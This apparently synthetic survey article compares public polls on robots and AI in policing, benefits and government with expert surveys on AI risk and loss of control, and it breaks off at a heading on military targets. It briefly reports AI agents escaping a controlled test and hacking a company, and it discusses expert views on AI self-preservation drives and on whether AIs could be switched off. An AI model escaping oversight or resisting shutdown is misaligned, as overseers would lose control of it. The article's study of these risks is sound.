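# Public fear of robots in government and policing, compared with expert assessments of AI risk

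## What people mean by robots in authority

Strictly speaking, a robot is a physical machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them, but people also use the word for artificial intelligence (AI) software that has no body, and many picture a robot when they hear "AI" in a poll question. "Robots in authority" can therefore mean physical machines or software that exercise the powers of a state, or help people exercise them, for example by patrolling a street, refusing a benefit claim or, in the extreme case, governing a country. Opinion researchers have asked the public about AI and robots for more than a decade. A much smaller group of specialists studies how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm, and their worries only partly overlap with the public's.

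### Three concerns and one police robot

Fear of robots in power covers at least three concerns. One is AI systems escaping human control and gaining power for themselves, which researchers usually call loss of control. Another is AI making or shaping official decisions about people, such as who gets bail. A third is rulers, officials or companies using AI to watch, coerce or rule everyone else. The same person can hold all three, and a single poll answer rarely shows which concerns a respondent has.

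Suppose a police department sends a four-legged robot to the door of an apartment where an armed man has barricaded himself. An officer around the corner steers it with a camera and a handset. This remotely operated robot holds no authority, because the officer decides what it does, and the officer and the department answer for the result. One can still object, for example because an officer who is out of danger may use force more readily, but the objection is to how people use the machine.

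If the department installs software that lets the same robot patrol alone and choose whom to stop, with nobody approving each choice, the robot becomes an autonomous system. A program now makes a judgment that an officer used to make. It may pick the wrong person, or pick members of some groups more often than others, and nobody may be able to explain why. This is decision by machines in office, but it is not a takeover. For a takeover, the software would have to resist recall or pursue a goal that no one gave it, with enough reach that people could not regain control. A single patrol robot that ignores its recall signal has a dangerous fault, but researchers who worry about loss of control have far more capable systems in mind.

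Finally, suppose a president commands ten thousand of these robots and nobody else can countermand the orders. The danger is that the robots work as designed and carry out every order. Human police officers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, so a ruler who depends on them needs some of their consent. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar recent argument that power stays distributed partly because states and economies need human labor and consent, and that replacing people with AI could weaken this check.

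A remedy for one concern may do nothing for another, or make it worse. A robot that always obeys its commander removes the worry about robots taking over, but it also gives an ambitious president a force that won't refuse his orders. Requiring a human to approve every police stop helps prevent bad automated decisions, but it doesn't restrain the president if that human answers to him.

Whether a robot is remotely operated or autonomous depends more on the particular function than on the whole machine. A robot may balance and climb stairs on its own while an officer chooses where it goes and what it does there. For questions of authority, that robot is remotely operated. Conversely, when a person approves two hundred alerts in a shift, the approval may be only nominal and the system effectively autonomous. A weapon that selects and attacks human targets without a person approving each attack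 is usually called a lethal autonomous weapon, or killer robot.

### What governments use now

Most robots that police forces have used so far are remotely operated. They are mainly bomb-disposal machines, along with camera-carrying robots that patrol or enter buildings ahead of officers. Nearly all the machines that shape official decisions are software. Face recognition compares a camera image with a database of known faces. A risk score estimates the likelihood of an event, such as a defendant missing a court date. Benefit and tax software checks claims and returns and flags some for review. A chatbot answers questions in ordinary language, while an AI agent carries out a chain of steps to reach a given goal, such as looking up a record, filling in a form and sending it. Zhang (2021) noted in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence* that most AI in use was commonplace software,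 not humanoid robots, and recent official lists fit that description.

The United States requires its federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses in 2025, about five times the 2023 number. Many are back-office tools, but 17 of the Social Security Administration's entries, roughly half its list, support benefits processing and other services, and 170 of the Justice Department's support law enforcement. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the total at 3,611, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818. It reports 105 percent growth since 2024, compared with Brookings' 69 percent, because the two use different totals for 2024. According to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement,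 FBI Doubles AI Applications*, the Federal Bureau of Investigation went from 19 listed uses to 50, nine of which are labeled "high-impact", including face recognition.

That label matters for judging when a machine "decides". Under the Biden administration, agencies had to flag AI uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes for people's rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed the test to uses that form "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had flagged under the old test and dropped under the new one, including software that triages threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of those cases, the agency said the output was not the principal basis for a decision. An official who reads a risk score and then signs the form has formally made the decision, but it is hard to tell from an inventory how much the score influenced it.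 More than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact entries also lack some of the required information on safeguards.

The armed forces have used general-purpose models too. Brookings cites Wall Street Journal reports that the US Defense Department used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to help with the attack on Venezuela and the capture of Nicolás Maduro.

These lists have obvious gaps. Agencies report on themselves, the Justice Department withheld some information under its disclosure rules, and the lists cover only the United States. Face recognition, at least, is used more widely, and Zhang cited a count of 98 countries using it by 2020.

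### Who counts as an expert

"Expert" has no fixed meaning in this field, and the definition researchers choose partly determines their results. Many surveys recruit people who have published at machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS. Other surveys include industry engineers who build AI products. AI safety and governance researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it, are a far smaller group, and a sample of conference authors will contain few of them.

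Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked all of these groups to rate the same statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability someone assigns to an AI catastrophe. The 111 respondents had taken graduate-level machine-learning courses or worked in the field for at least a year.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
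|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups differ little on whether advanced systems will develop something like a drive to preserve themselves, but they disagree strongly on whether people could then switch the systems off, which is close to the center of the concern about takeover. Safety researchers made up only 9.3 percent of the sample, or about ten people at most, and every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that seven of them answered. Most came from a single fellowship program in Cambridge, and only about a tenth of the people Field emailed responded.

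Field leans toward unfamiliarity with the arguments as the reason the groups differ. He found that 63 percent of his respondents knew at most the name of instrumental convergence, the idea that capable agents will tend to seek things like self-preservation whatever their final goal. Those who knew the term were less inclined to call the risks overstated. But the correlation is weak (−0.23), and the causation could easily run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature. Field also had his respondents read short passages, some of them arguing for the risk, and their opinions barely changed. If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause, their opinions would probably have changed a bit more.

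Working habits may be another explanation. Engineers tend to reason from the failures of systems they have worked with, while safety researchers tend to reason from what a much more advanced system might do. Self-selection must also play some part, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up safety research.

Saeri and colleagues defined experts differently again. Their 272 experts needed at least two years in a relevant role, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Among other routes into the study, people could nominate themselves through a public form. The researchers warn that self-nominated experts may be more concerned than experts in general. Participants also rated only the risks they said they knew about, which may be the ones that concern them most.

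Selection can change a survey's results a great deal, most clearly in a group with no claim to expertise. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The question was adapted from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median answer was 5 percent and whose mean was 16.2 percent because a minority gave much higher figures. The audience's mean before the event began was 50.5 percent. Small changes in wording and answer format, and the two years between the surveys, account for some of that gap, but a good part of it probably comes from who attends such an event.

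A further limit, unrelated to sampling, is that people who know how to train neural networks are not necessarily authorities on policing or welfare law. A judge or a benefits caseworker may know more than a well-published AI researcher about what goes wrong when machines make official decisions.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A representative poll can show how common an opinion is in a population at a given time. With a random sample of 1,000 people, the margin of error at the usual 95 percent confidence level is at most about 3 percentage points either way; for a subgroup of 100, it is closer to 10. But most polls on AI don't use random samples. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) drew on a database of 189 public opinion studies and found that, where the sampling method could be classified, only 18 percent used probability samples, in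 which everyone has a known chance of selection. Only 11 percent of the survey questions offered a "don't know" option; on the rest, people with no opinion had to give one. A few percent of respondents will also agree to almost anything. In an Ipsos poll, 6 percent claimed to know "a great deal" about a political candidate Ipsos had invented. A finding that 5 percent of the public wants robot rulers would therefore deserve some suspicion.

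In that database, 88 percent of the questions were about what people know or believe, and 4 percent were about what they feel. Much of what headlines call fear of AI is a belief about risk, and someone can think a harm is likely without being afraid of it.

A survey experiment can show what causes people's answers to change. Researchers randomly assign respondents different texts, such as one describing a police robot with a human operator and one describing a robot without, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from the text. Field's reading passages worked this way. But respondents usually react only once, for a few minutes, to a paragraph about an imaginary robot, so these experiments don't show whether the effect lasts or how people would behave if they met a real robot on the street. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies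 of public attitudes and found that about 12 percent used survey experiments and nearly 60 percent used ordinary surveys, so there is much more evidence about what people think than about why.

Media studies, which count and classify what newspapers and films depict, were even rarer in that review; about 3 percent of the studies analyzed news media. Researchers can use them to measure how often killer robots appear in coverage, but they need separate evidence to determine whether audiences believe what they see.

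A case report can prove that something is possible because it has happened, and often shows how it happened, including which official relied on which program and who caught the error. It can't show how often such things happen, since journalists and courts mostly hear about the failures. A written threat analysis covers harms that may not have happened yet. Its writer sets out the steps from present conditions to a bad outcome, and readers can test each step, but they can't learn from the analysis how often the harm occurs.

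Surveys of experts attach probabilities to such scenarios, but these are less solid than they look. Saeri and colleagues say that their probabilities summarize the panel's beliefs and are not calibrated real-world frequencies. Their top category of harm, "catastrophic", also includes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses and "authoritarian lock-in", so two experts who gave the same percentage may have had different disasters in mind.

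A gap between public and expert opinion does not by itself show which side is wrong. The two groups may have answered different questions, one thinking of a humanoid officer and the other of a fraud-detection program. The experts may be a skewed sample, the public may have picked an answer without having a settled view, or both may be wrong. Part of the disagreement may also be about values. Saeri and colleagues make this distinction within their own panel: who is exposed to a risk is largely a factual question that better evidence could settle, while who should be responsible for it depends largely on values. Technical knowledge helps with questions of exposure, but it gives experts no special standing on whether a program should be allowed to refuse someone bail. The public and the experts can disagree about that without either having made a factual error.

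## Polls on whether AI will take control

General polls about AI rarely mention police officers or officials. They usually ask whether AI might take control of people or wipe them out, and whether the companies that build it deserve trust. American pollsters asked such questions repeatedly in the fall of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and hacked another company, and leading industry figures called for a slowdown. The share of people who appear worried ranges from about one in ten to nearly three in four, and differences between the questions probably explain most of that range.

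### American polls in 2026

Fox News came closest to asking about a takeover by machines when it asked 1,004 registered voters, between February 28 and March 2, how concerned they were that AI will eventually take control of humans. Fifty-two percent were extremely or very concerned, and 47 percent were not very or not at all concerned. That 5-point gap is within its margin of error of about 6 points, so voters were split roughly evenly. Concern was higher among very conservative voters (63 percent), households with incomes under $50,000 (59 percent) and Republicans (58 percent). More voters, 80 percent, were extremely or very concerned that AI is eroding trust in what they see and hear.

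Later polls asked about extinction more often than about control. The Argument, a US magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3. Of these, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). In September, Politico asked more than 2,000 adults about the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. About two thirds called it at least "moderate", 17 percent were "almost certain", and 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes these results as terror, although respondents had only estimated a chance.

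ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults on October 9–13 to rate several risks from the growth of AI. One third saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 percent), many jobs disappearing (65 percent) and people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62 percent). That last risk is also a loss of control, but it would happen gradually as people came to depend on AI, without a machine seizing power.

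In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, eight in ten adults wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and as many wanted it to protect workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that the eight in ten had called human control "extremely" or "very" important, and that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, while 8 percent said too slow. People can want the government to keep AI under control without expecting it to escape. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the AP, mentioned the film *Terminator*, but his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks.

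Republicans were among the more worried groups in the Fox News poll, but by the fall Democrats were usually more worried. In the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. About three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans told the AP's pollsters that AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar gap in an Economist/YouGov poll of September 18–21, in which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and his supporters may have followed him. But of these questions, only Fox's was about AI taking control, and conservative voters may dislike that idea more than they fear extinction.

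### Fear of machines and fear of the people who use them

On September 30, 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* reported that 73 percent of adults were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned). But when asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Another 2 percent volunteered that neither would happen, and 12 percent gave no opinion.

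Among 100 adults answering in the same proportions, 73 would be concerned about survival and 52 would worry more about human users. These add up to 125, so at least 25 people would have given both answers. If the two answers were independent, about 38 would have given both. Even if all 33 people who chose autonomous agents were also concerned about survival, 40 of the 73 would not have chosen agents.

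These 40 people's answers are consistent. The survival question concerns one danger on its own, while respondents rank two dangers in the other. Someone who is quite worried about rogue agents and even more worried about terrorists with a capable chatbot would answer "very concerned" to the first and "humans" to the second. It also takes little to be somewhat concerned, as in the first question, about something that could happen. And that question doesn't specify how AI would threaten survival, so it also covers a person using AI to design a deadly virus, with no machine out of control.

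Neither number measures how many Americans fear a takeover by machines. The 73 percent includes people who were thinking of human misuse, and the 33 percent leaves out people who fear autonomous agents a great deal but fear human users slightly more. The true figure is probably somewhere in the wide range between them.

The ranking looks fairly solid because another pollster found the same one. CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults on September 16–18. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and even more worry that people will use the models to harm others. Most respondents worried about both, so the order doesn't seem to depend on making people choose between them.

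### Trust in companies and government

"Humans" in Quinnipiac's question could mean scammers, terrorists, companies or governments. Other poll questions measure how suspicious Americans are of AI companies. On May 13–15, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults, "Do you think AI companies and developers are trying to encourage AI's use to...?" and offered four endings.

| Ending | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
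| Give themselves more power | 78% | 22% |
| Replace human workers with AI | 78% | 22% |
| Make scientific and medical advancements | 71% | 29% |
| Make tasks easier for people to do | 68% | 32% |

Eighty-three percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans said the companies want more power. But large majorities said yes to all four endings, including the flattering ones, and some respondents may have agreed with whatever they were asked. "Power" could also mean market share, influence over politicians or something closer to rule by technology companies, and the answers don't show which.

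Direct questions about trust give similar results. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45 percent had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29 percent said "not so much", and 3 percent had a lot. A Gallup and Bentley University survey covered by Semafor found that only 27 percent trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults, taken in the four days to September 20, in which 73 percent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Even so, most people do not dismiss the companies' warnings. In the Politico poll, only 26 percent thought AI leaders were warning of existential risk as a marketing stunt.

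Most Americans want the government to restrain AI companies but doubt that it will. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent favored making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. In a May CBS News poll, two thirds of respondents said government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately. This skepticism extended across age groups and education levels, though Republicans were divided (CBS News, *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). In the ABC poll, 49 percent of respondents trusted neither party to handle AI.

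In a YouGov survey about technology in general, 76 percent of Americans were concerned about its effect on government surveillance, but only 41 percent were concerned that a technology would end the human race. These results provide little evidence about the more extreme case of a president who uses AI to stay in power.

### Other countries

The polling firm Public First surveyed people in 15 countries, including France, Japan, Nigeria and Vietnam. According to GZERO Media (2026), the most common fears included losing their jobs, losing human control over advanced AI, and misuse by bad actors, and many respondents described scenarios in which AI "takes control".

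The science site Naked Science and the polling group Russian Field surveyed 1,800 Russian adults online on November 3–6, 2026, asking whether fears that AI could escape human control are justified or exaggerated. Eighteen percent called them definitely justified and 41 percent somewhat justified, while 31 percent called them exaggerated and 10 percent couldn't say. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* ("Most Russians call the threat of losing control over AI real," 2026) puts the "justified" total at over 60 percent, though the two figures add up to 59.

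Among Russians, 68 percent of those over 60 called the fears justified, compared with 49 percent of those under 30. In the United States, younger people tend to be more worried than older people. Americans under 30 expressed more concern than those over 60 in the AP-NORC poll, and 65 percent of those under 30 said in ABC's poll that AI is bad for society, compared with 53 percent of people aged 40 and over. But the American questions covered more than loss of control, and young people may have been thinking of jobs or the environment.

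YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the most likely causes of human extinction from a list. Depending on the country, 9 to 16 percent included robots or AI among their top three, while 53 to 65 percent included nuclear war. People who find the idea of rogue AI alarming may still think other causes of extinction are more likely.

### The trend since 2018

Few pollsters have repeated the same AI question for long, which made it hard for Our World in Data to find trends in American attitudes. The few usable series included two by YouGov, one on workers' fear of automation and one on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence.

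In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one of the first large surveys, of 2,000 American adults. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", roughly machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Twelve percent expected the outcome to be extremely bad, possibly human extinction, and another 22 percent expected it to be bad on balance. The Sentience Institute, a research organization, ran its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) surveys in 2021 and 2023. By 2023, 63 percent of its American respondents favored a ban on AI smarter than humans.

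Zhang and Dafoe's 12 percent and The Argument's 27 percent aren't directly comparable, because Zhang and Dafoe asked how good or bad the outcome would be, while The Argument asked whether extinction was likely. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference reflects a real increase in fear of extinction. Support for controlling AI seems not to have changed much. In 2018, 82 percent agreed that robots and AI require careful management, and eight in ten now want the government to keep AI under human control. These two questions also differ, but broad support for controlling the technology clearly predates ChatGPT.

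Quinnipiac has repeated one question consistently enough to show recent change. In March 2026, 55 percent said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By September the share was 53 percent. The increase therefore came before the summer's incidents and September's warnings, and those events did not raise the share further. People also did not feel better informed than they had a year earlier. In the trend tables of Quinnipiac University (2026), 45 percent claimed to know a great deal or a good amount about AI in March 2026, compared with 47 percent the year before.

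Gallup and Bentley found that nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31 percent a year before. Attitudes had improved over the previous two years, so opinion has not moved in one direction since ChatGPT appeared. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 percent of respondents thought AI was having a negative impact on society, the highest share since the pollsters began asking in March. That was 3 points higher than in August, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

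Comparing results from different pollsters over a few months is even riskier. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that 71 percent of respondents to an Economist/YouGov poll in May said AI was moving too fast. The AP-NORC figure published in October was 64 percent. Differences in sampling or wording are a more likely explanation for the gap than a drop in concern over the summer.

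### What the wording does

The questions about survival and control differ in several ways at once, and the results follow the wording fairly closely.

| Poll | Subject of the question | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| Politico, in Landymore | Chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | At least moderate | About two thirds |
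| Fox News | AI will eventually take control of humans | Extremely or very concerned | 52% |
| YouGov on technology | A technology will cause the end of the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 41% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, in The Pulse of NH | Human extinction due to the growth of AI | High risk | 33% |
| The Argument, in Jain | Humanity going extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| YouGov, Western countries | Most likely causes of human extinction | Robots or AI in the top three | 9–16% |

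YouGov's question about technology in general got far fewer worried answers (41 percent, in the fourth row) than Quinnipiac's question about AI. This is odd because anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that a technology will. Timing may explain part of the difference, but the wording also differed. YouGov asked whether a technology *will* cause the *end* of humanity, while Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could potentially threaten* it, which is much easier to agree with.

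Poll results also depend heavily on where the pollster draws the line between worried and not worried. Quinnipiac's headline figure would have been 38 percent if it had counted only the "very concerned". Politico's figure falls from two thirds to 17 percent if only the "almost certain" count. Fox News reports no middle answer between "very" and "not very" concerned, so voters who were somewhat concerned had to choose a side, and it's impossible to know how many of them are among the 52 percent.

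The bottom row comes from a ranking. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let people in the August 2025 American version choose up to three causes of extinction, and 55 percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic. Someone who believes all three are likelier than AI would not choose AI, even if they were very afraid of it.

Letting respondents avoid taking a side changes the results at least as much. Reuters/Ipsos and ABC/Post/Ipsos asked about AI's effect on society three weeks apart. In the Reuters poll, 39 percent were negative, 11 percent were positive and the other half were unsure or didn't answer. In the ABC poll, almost everyone took a side, with 57 percent calling AI bad for society and 42 percent calling it good. Opinion is very unlikely to have changed that much in three weeks. Many people with no firm view probably stayed neutral in the Reuters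 poll and picked a side in the ABC poll.

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults between June 16 and July 19 what impact AI would have on the country over ten years. According to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 39 percent expected a negative impact and 18 percent a positive one, while 35 percent chose "equal" and 8 percent weren't sure. Without the last two options, the poll could have shown a clear pessimistic majority.

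### How firm the opinions are, and how much they matter

Annenberg's pollsters also measured how stable these opinions are, using 1,241 respondents who had answered the same questions about four months earlier. Excluding people who were unsure in either round, there was a moderate correlation of 0.64 between a person's two answers on AI's expected impact, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place relative to everyone else and 0 would mean that the first answer didn't help predict the second. The correlation was about the same for how often people said they used AI (0.66), which can really change in four months. So most people probably weren't answering at random, but many shifted. Answers about machines taking control, which hardly anyone has experienced, may well be less stable.

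*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, which Rutgers published in 2026, draws on an online survey of 5,154 adults in July. Ognyanova, one of its researchers, concluded that using AI seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge.

Voters who worry about AI have also rarely made it a top issue. In The Argument's poll, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to end humanity, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely and left AI out, so only about 2 percent held that view and made AI a priority. Most of the 6 percent therefore did not think extinction was likely, and were presumably more worried about something else, such as jobs.

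Puck (2026) found something similar among voters in July. Given a list of issues, 4 percent chose AI as the first or second most important facing the country, compared with 8 percent for crime and 6 percent for the environment and climate change. Even fewer would probably have named AI without a list. Public First's respondents readily described AI taking control, but they were already answering a survey about AI.

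People who expect a catastrophe but don't treat it as important may not believe what they told the pollster, in which case the 27 percent is too high. Or they may believe it but see nothing they or a politician could do about it. Theusch, the truck driver, told the AP that he had no way to control where AI goes. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs offer a third explanation, that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, after which opinion can change quickly.

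Annenberg's results on data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI, fit that last explanation. Between the winter and summer surveys, opposition to new local data centers rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share expecting AI to harm the country hardly changed. People can picture a nearby data center much more easily than a machine in power. But they may object to its noise or its effect on their electricity bills, whatever they think about AI.

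## Surveys on robots and AI in particular public jobs

Many people who would let a program match the unemployed with vacancies would not let one decide who gets parole. Unlike general polls about AI, surveys about specific public jobs capture such differences, because respondents can picture a clerk or a police officer and compare the machine with someone they have dealt with. But this means their answers about robot officials also depend on what they think of human ones.

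### Robot civil servants, doctors and police in Taiwan

Between January 9 and 31, 2023, researchers in Taiwan telephoned 1,282 adults and asked how much they agreed with statements about robots in three jobs. The researchers used the word "robot" because they thought people would find it more concrete than "AI".

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | Neutral or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots would provide better civil services than human civil servants | 45.6% | 50.1% | 4.4% |
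| Robots would provide better medical services than human physicians | 30.0% | 64.9% | 5.1% |
| Robot police would make people feel safer than human police | 28.7% | 66.5% | 4.8% |

Agreement that robots would do better than people was much higher for civil servants than for physicians or police, and the gap between those two is too small to mean much. Anyone who expected a robot clerk to be just as good as a human one had reason to disagree, so the 50.1 percent in the first row doesn't measure opposition to robot clerks. Only about one person in twenty was neutral or gave no answer, which is very few for a question about machines that hardly anyone had encountered. Many respondents probably formed their opinion during the phone call.

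Men were slightly more favorable than women across the three jobs, averaging 8.2 against 7.5 on a scale from 3 to 15. Age made a difference only for the job of civil servant, where people under 50 were a little more favorable than older people.

### The power-distance hypothesis

The researchers expected acceptance of robots to depend on power distance, a term from Geert Hofstede's studies of national cultures for how far less powerful people accept and expect that power is unequal. They argue that people in Taiwan defer more to doctors and police officers than to clerks, and often can't follow how a doctor reaches a decision. A robot whose workings even experts struggle to explain would make such decisions even harder to follow. The researchers therefore predicted that people would resist robots most in the jobs where they already defer most. As predicted, respondents accepted robots less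 as physicians and police officers than as civil servants.

This result only weakly supports the hypothesis. The researchers based their ranking of the three jobs on earlier studies and didn't measure how much their own respondents deferred to anyone. With only three jobs, any other trait that doctors and police share and clerks lack would fit the result equally well. For example, doctors' and police officers' mistakes can kill people. The researchers also suggest this explanation, mentioning surgery and firearms.

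Other surveys help to distinguish the effect of deference from that of danger. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports that 49 percent of respondents in a British Science Association poll would not trust a robot to drive a public bus. Danger can explain this distrust better than deference can, since hardly anyone defers to a bus driver. Most Europeans also oppose software for parole decisions, which can't physically injure anyone, so physical danger explains only part of the opposition. A mistake by either machine would have serious consequences, and this probably explains more of the Taiwanese result than deference does.

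The wording also put robot police at a disadvantage. The statements about civil servants and physicians concerned the quality of their services, while the one about police concerned whether people would "feel safer". Someone might expect robot officers to be more honest and consistent than human ones and still feel uneasy when one approaches. If the wording had been the same for every job, the 17-point gap between civil servants and police might well have been smaller, though it probably would not have disappeared.

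The combined scores are also unreliable because the answers they average are only loosely related. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of questions go together, was 0.61 for the three robot questions, 0.60 for familiarity with technology and 0.52 for the perceived social value of technology. Researchers usually want it to be about 0.7 or higher. The low values don't affect the percentages in the table, each of which comes from a single question. If people do judge robots job by job, their answers about different jobs should be only loosely related.

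Finally, the researchers ran a regression, a statistical model that predicts one answer from others. They used age, education, gender and attitudes to technology to predict each person's overall acceptance of robots, now including a robot boss and a robot colleague. Together, these factors explained 8 percent of the differences between people. The best predictor was the belief that technology lets people speak freely and gives disadvantaged groups a fairer chance. The model didn't include deference to doctors or police, so it can't test the power-distance hypothesis.

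Surprisingly, people in the survey who thought that the government would use technology to control thoughts and behavior, or that their own skills would become obsolete, were slightly more accepting of robots. The researchers suggest that such worries may push people to engage with technology. Another possible explanation is that some people agree with most statements an interviewer reads to them, which would raise their scores for both worry and acceptance of robots.

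### Police robots and police software

In a British study published in 2017 by the Royal Society, the national academy of sciences, participants worried less about predictive policing than about household robots and self-driving cars, Rodriguez reports in *Self-driving cars or predictive policing*. Predictive policing is software that forecasts where crimes will happen or who may commit them. Participants were most afraid that a robot would physically hurt them, so machines that would be near them seemed the riskiest.

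The British and Taiwanese results are compatible because the Taiwanese respondents had to imagine a robot officer, while the British respondents were considering a program that advises human officers. People may therefore dislike robot police largely because they would be strong and possibly armed machines, and may object much less to software that helps decide whom the police visit.

That doesn't make the software less risky, because a biased policing program can send officers to the wrong doors across a whole city, while a faulty household robot endangers one family. Alison Powell, a researcher at the London School of Economics, told Rodriguez that companies often present new technologies as personal, which makes it harder for people to see risks to a whole system. The examples participants heard also affected their views. The example for medical diagnosis was an impressive breast cancer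 study, which left them confident that the software would not misdiagnose anyone.

Support for police technology is also a poor measure of trust in it. In a 2023 US study in *PLOS One*, people's support for AI in police surveillance exceeded their trust in it, a pattern the study called a "trust paradox". These attitudes are compatible. Someone may believe that face recognition makes mistakes and still want the police to use it, because they think it will catch enough criminals to be worth the errors or because they expect the errors to affect other people.

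Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, surveyed 690 US local officials in October 2020 and found a similar gap for self-driving cars. Thirty-nine percent of the officials were more supportive of the technology than willing to ride in it, and the reverse was true of only 10 percent.

### Benefits, visas and parole

IE University in Spain has surveyed Europeans about technology since 2019. In 2024 it asked 3,006 adults in ten countries whether they were comfortable with AI making six kinds of public decision (*European Tech Insights 2024*, 2024). Respondents could accept fully automatic AI, accept AI with some human supervision, or reject it.

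| Decision | Fully automatic | With human supervision | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting job seekers to opportunities | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Optimizing city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Eligibility for welfare and amounts | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Eligibility for immigration visas | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Eligibility for parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

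Opposition to AI rises with how much the affected person could lose. According to the university's summary, 79 percent favor using AI to match job seekers with work, but more than two thirds of those in favor want a human to supervise it. For every task, fewer than a quarter of respondents accepted a fully automatic decision. The question does not specify whether supervision means reading every file or giving only nominal approval.

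Opinion varied widely between countries. British respondents were the most opposed on five of the six tasks, and 80 percent of them rejected AI for parole. Romania was the only country where a majority (56 percent) accepted AI for parole. Across all ten countries, 86.5 percent wanted governments to get citizens' approval before using AI for these services, although 61 percent didn't know whether their own government was already using it for them.

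Doubts about the software's accuracy can't fully explain the opposition. In the ninth round of its online discussions, called Global Dialogues, the research organization Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6 percent said AI should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 percent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. One reason many participants endorsed was that humans, unlike AI, have to live with the decisions.

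Europeans gave a similar answer about authority at work. In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), 90.3 percent of 3,010 adults preferred a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes to a flawless AI boss. Some respondents may have doubted that an AI boss could be flawless, but such a large majority suggests that many people care about who has authority over them, as well as how well that authority performs.

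### Military targets

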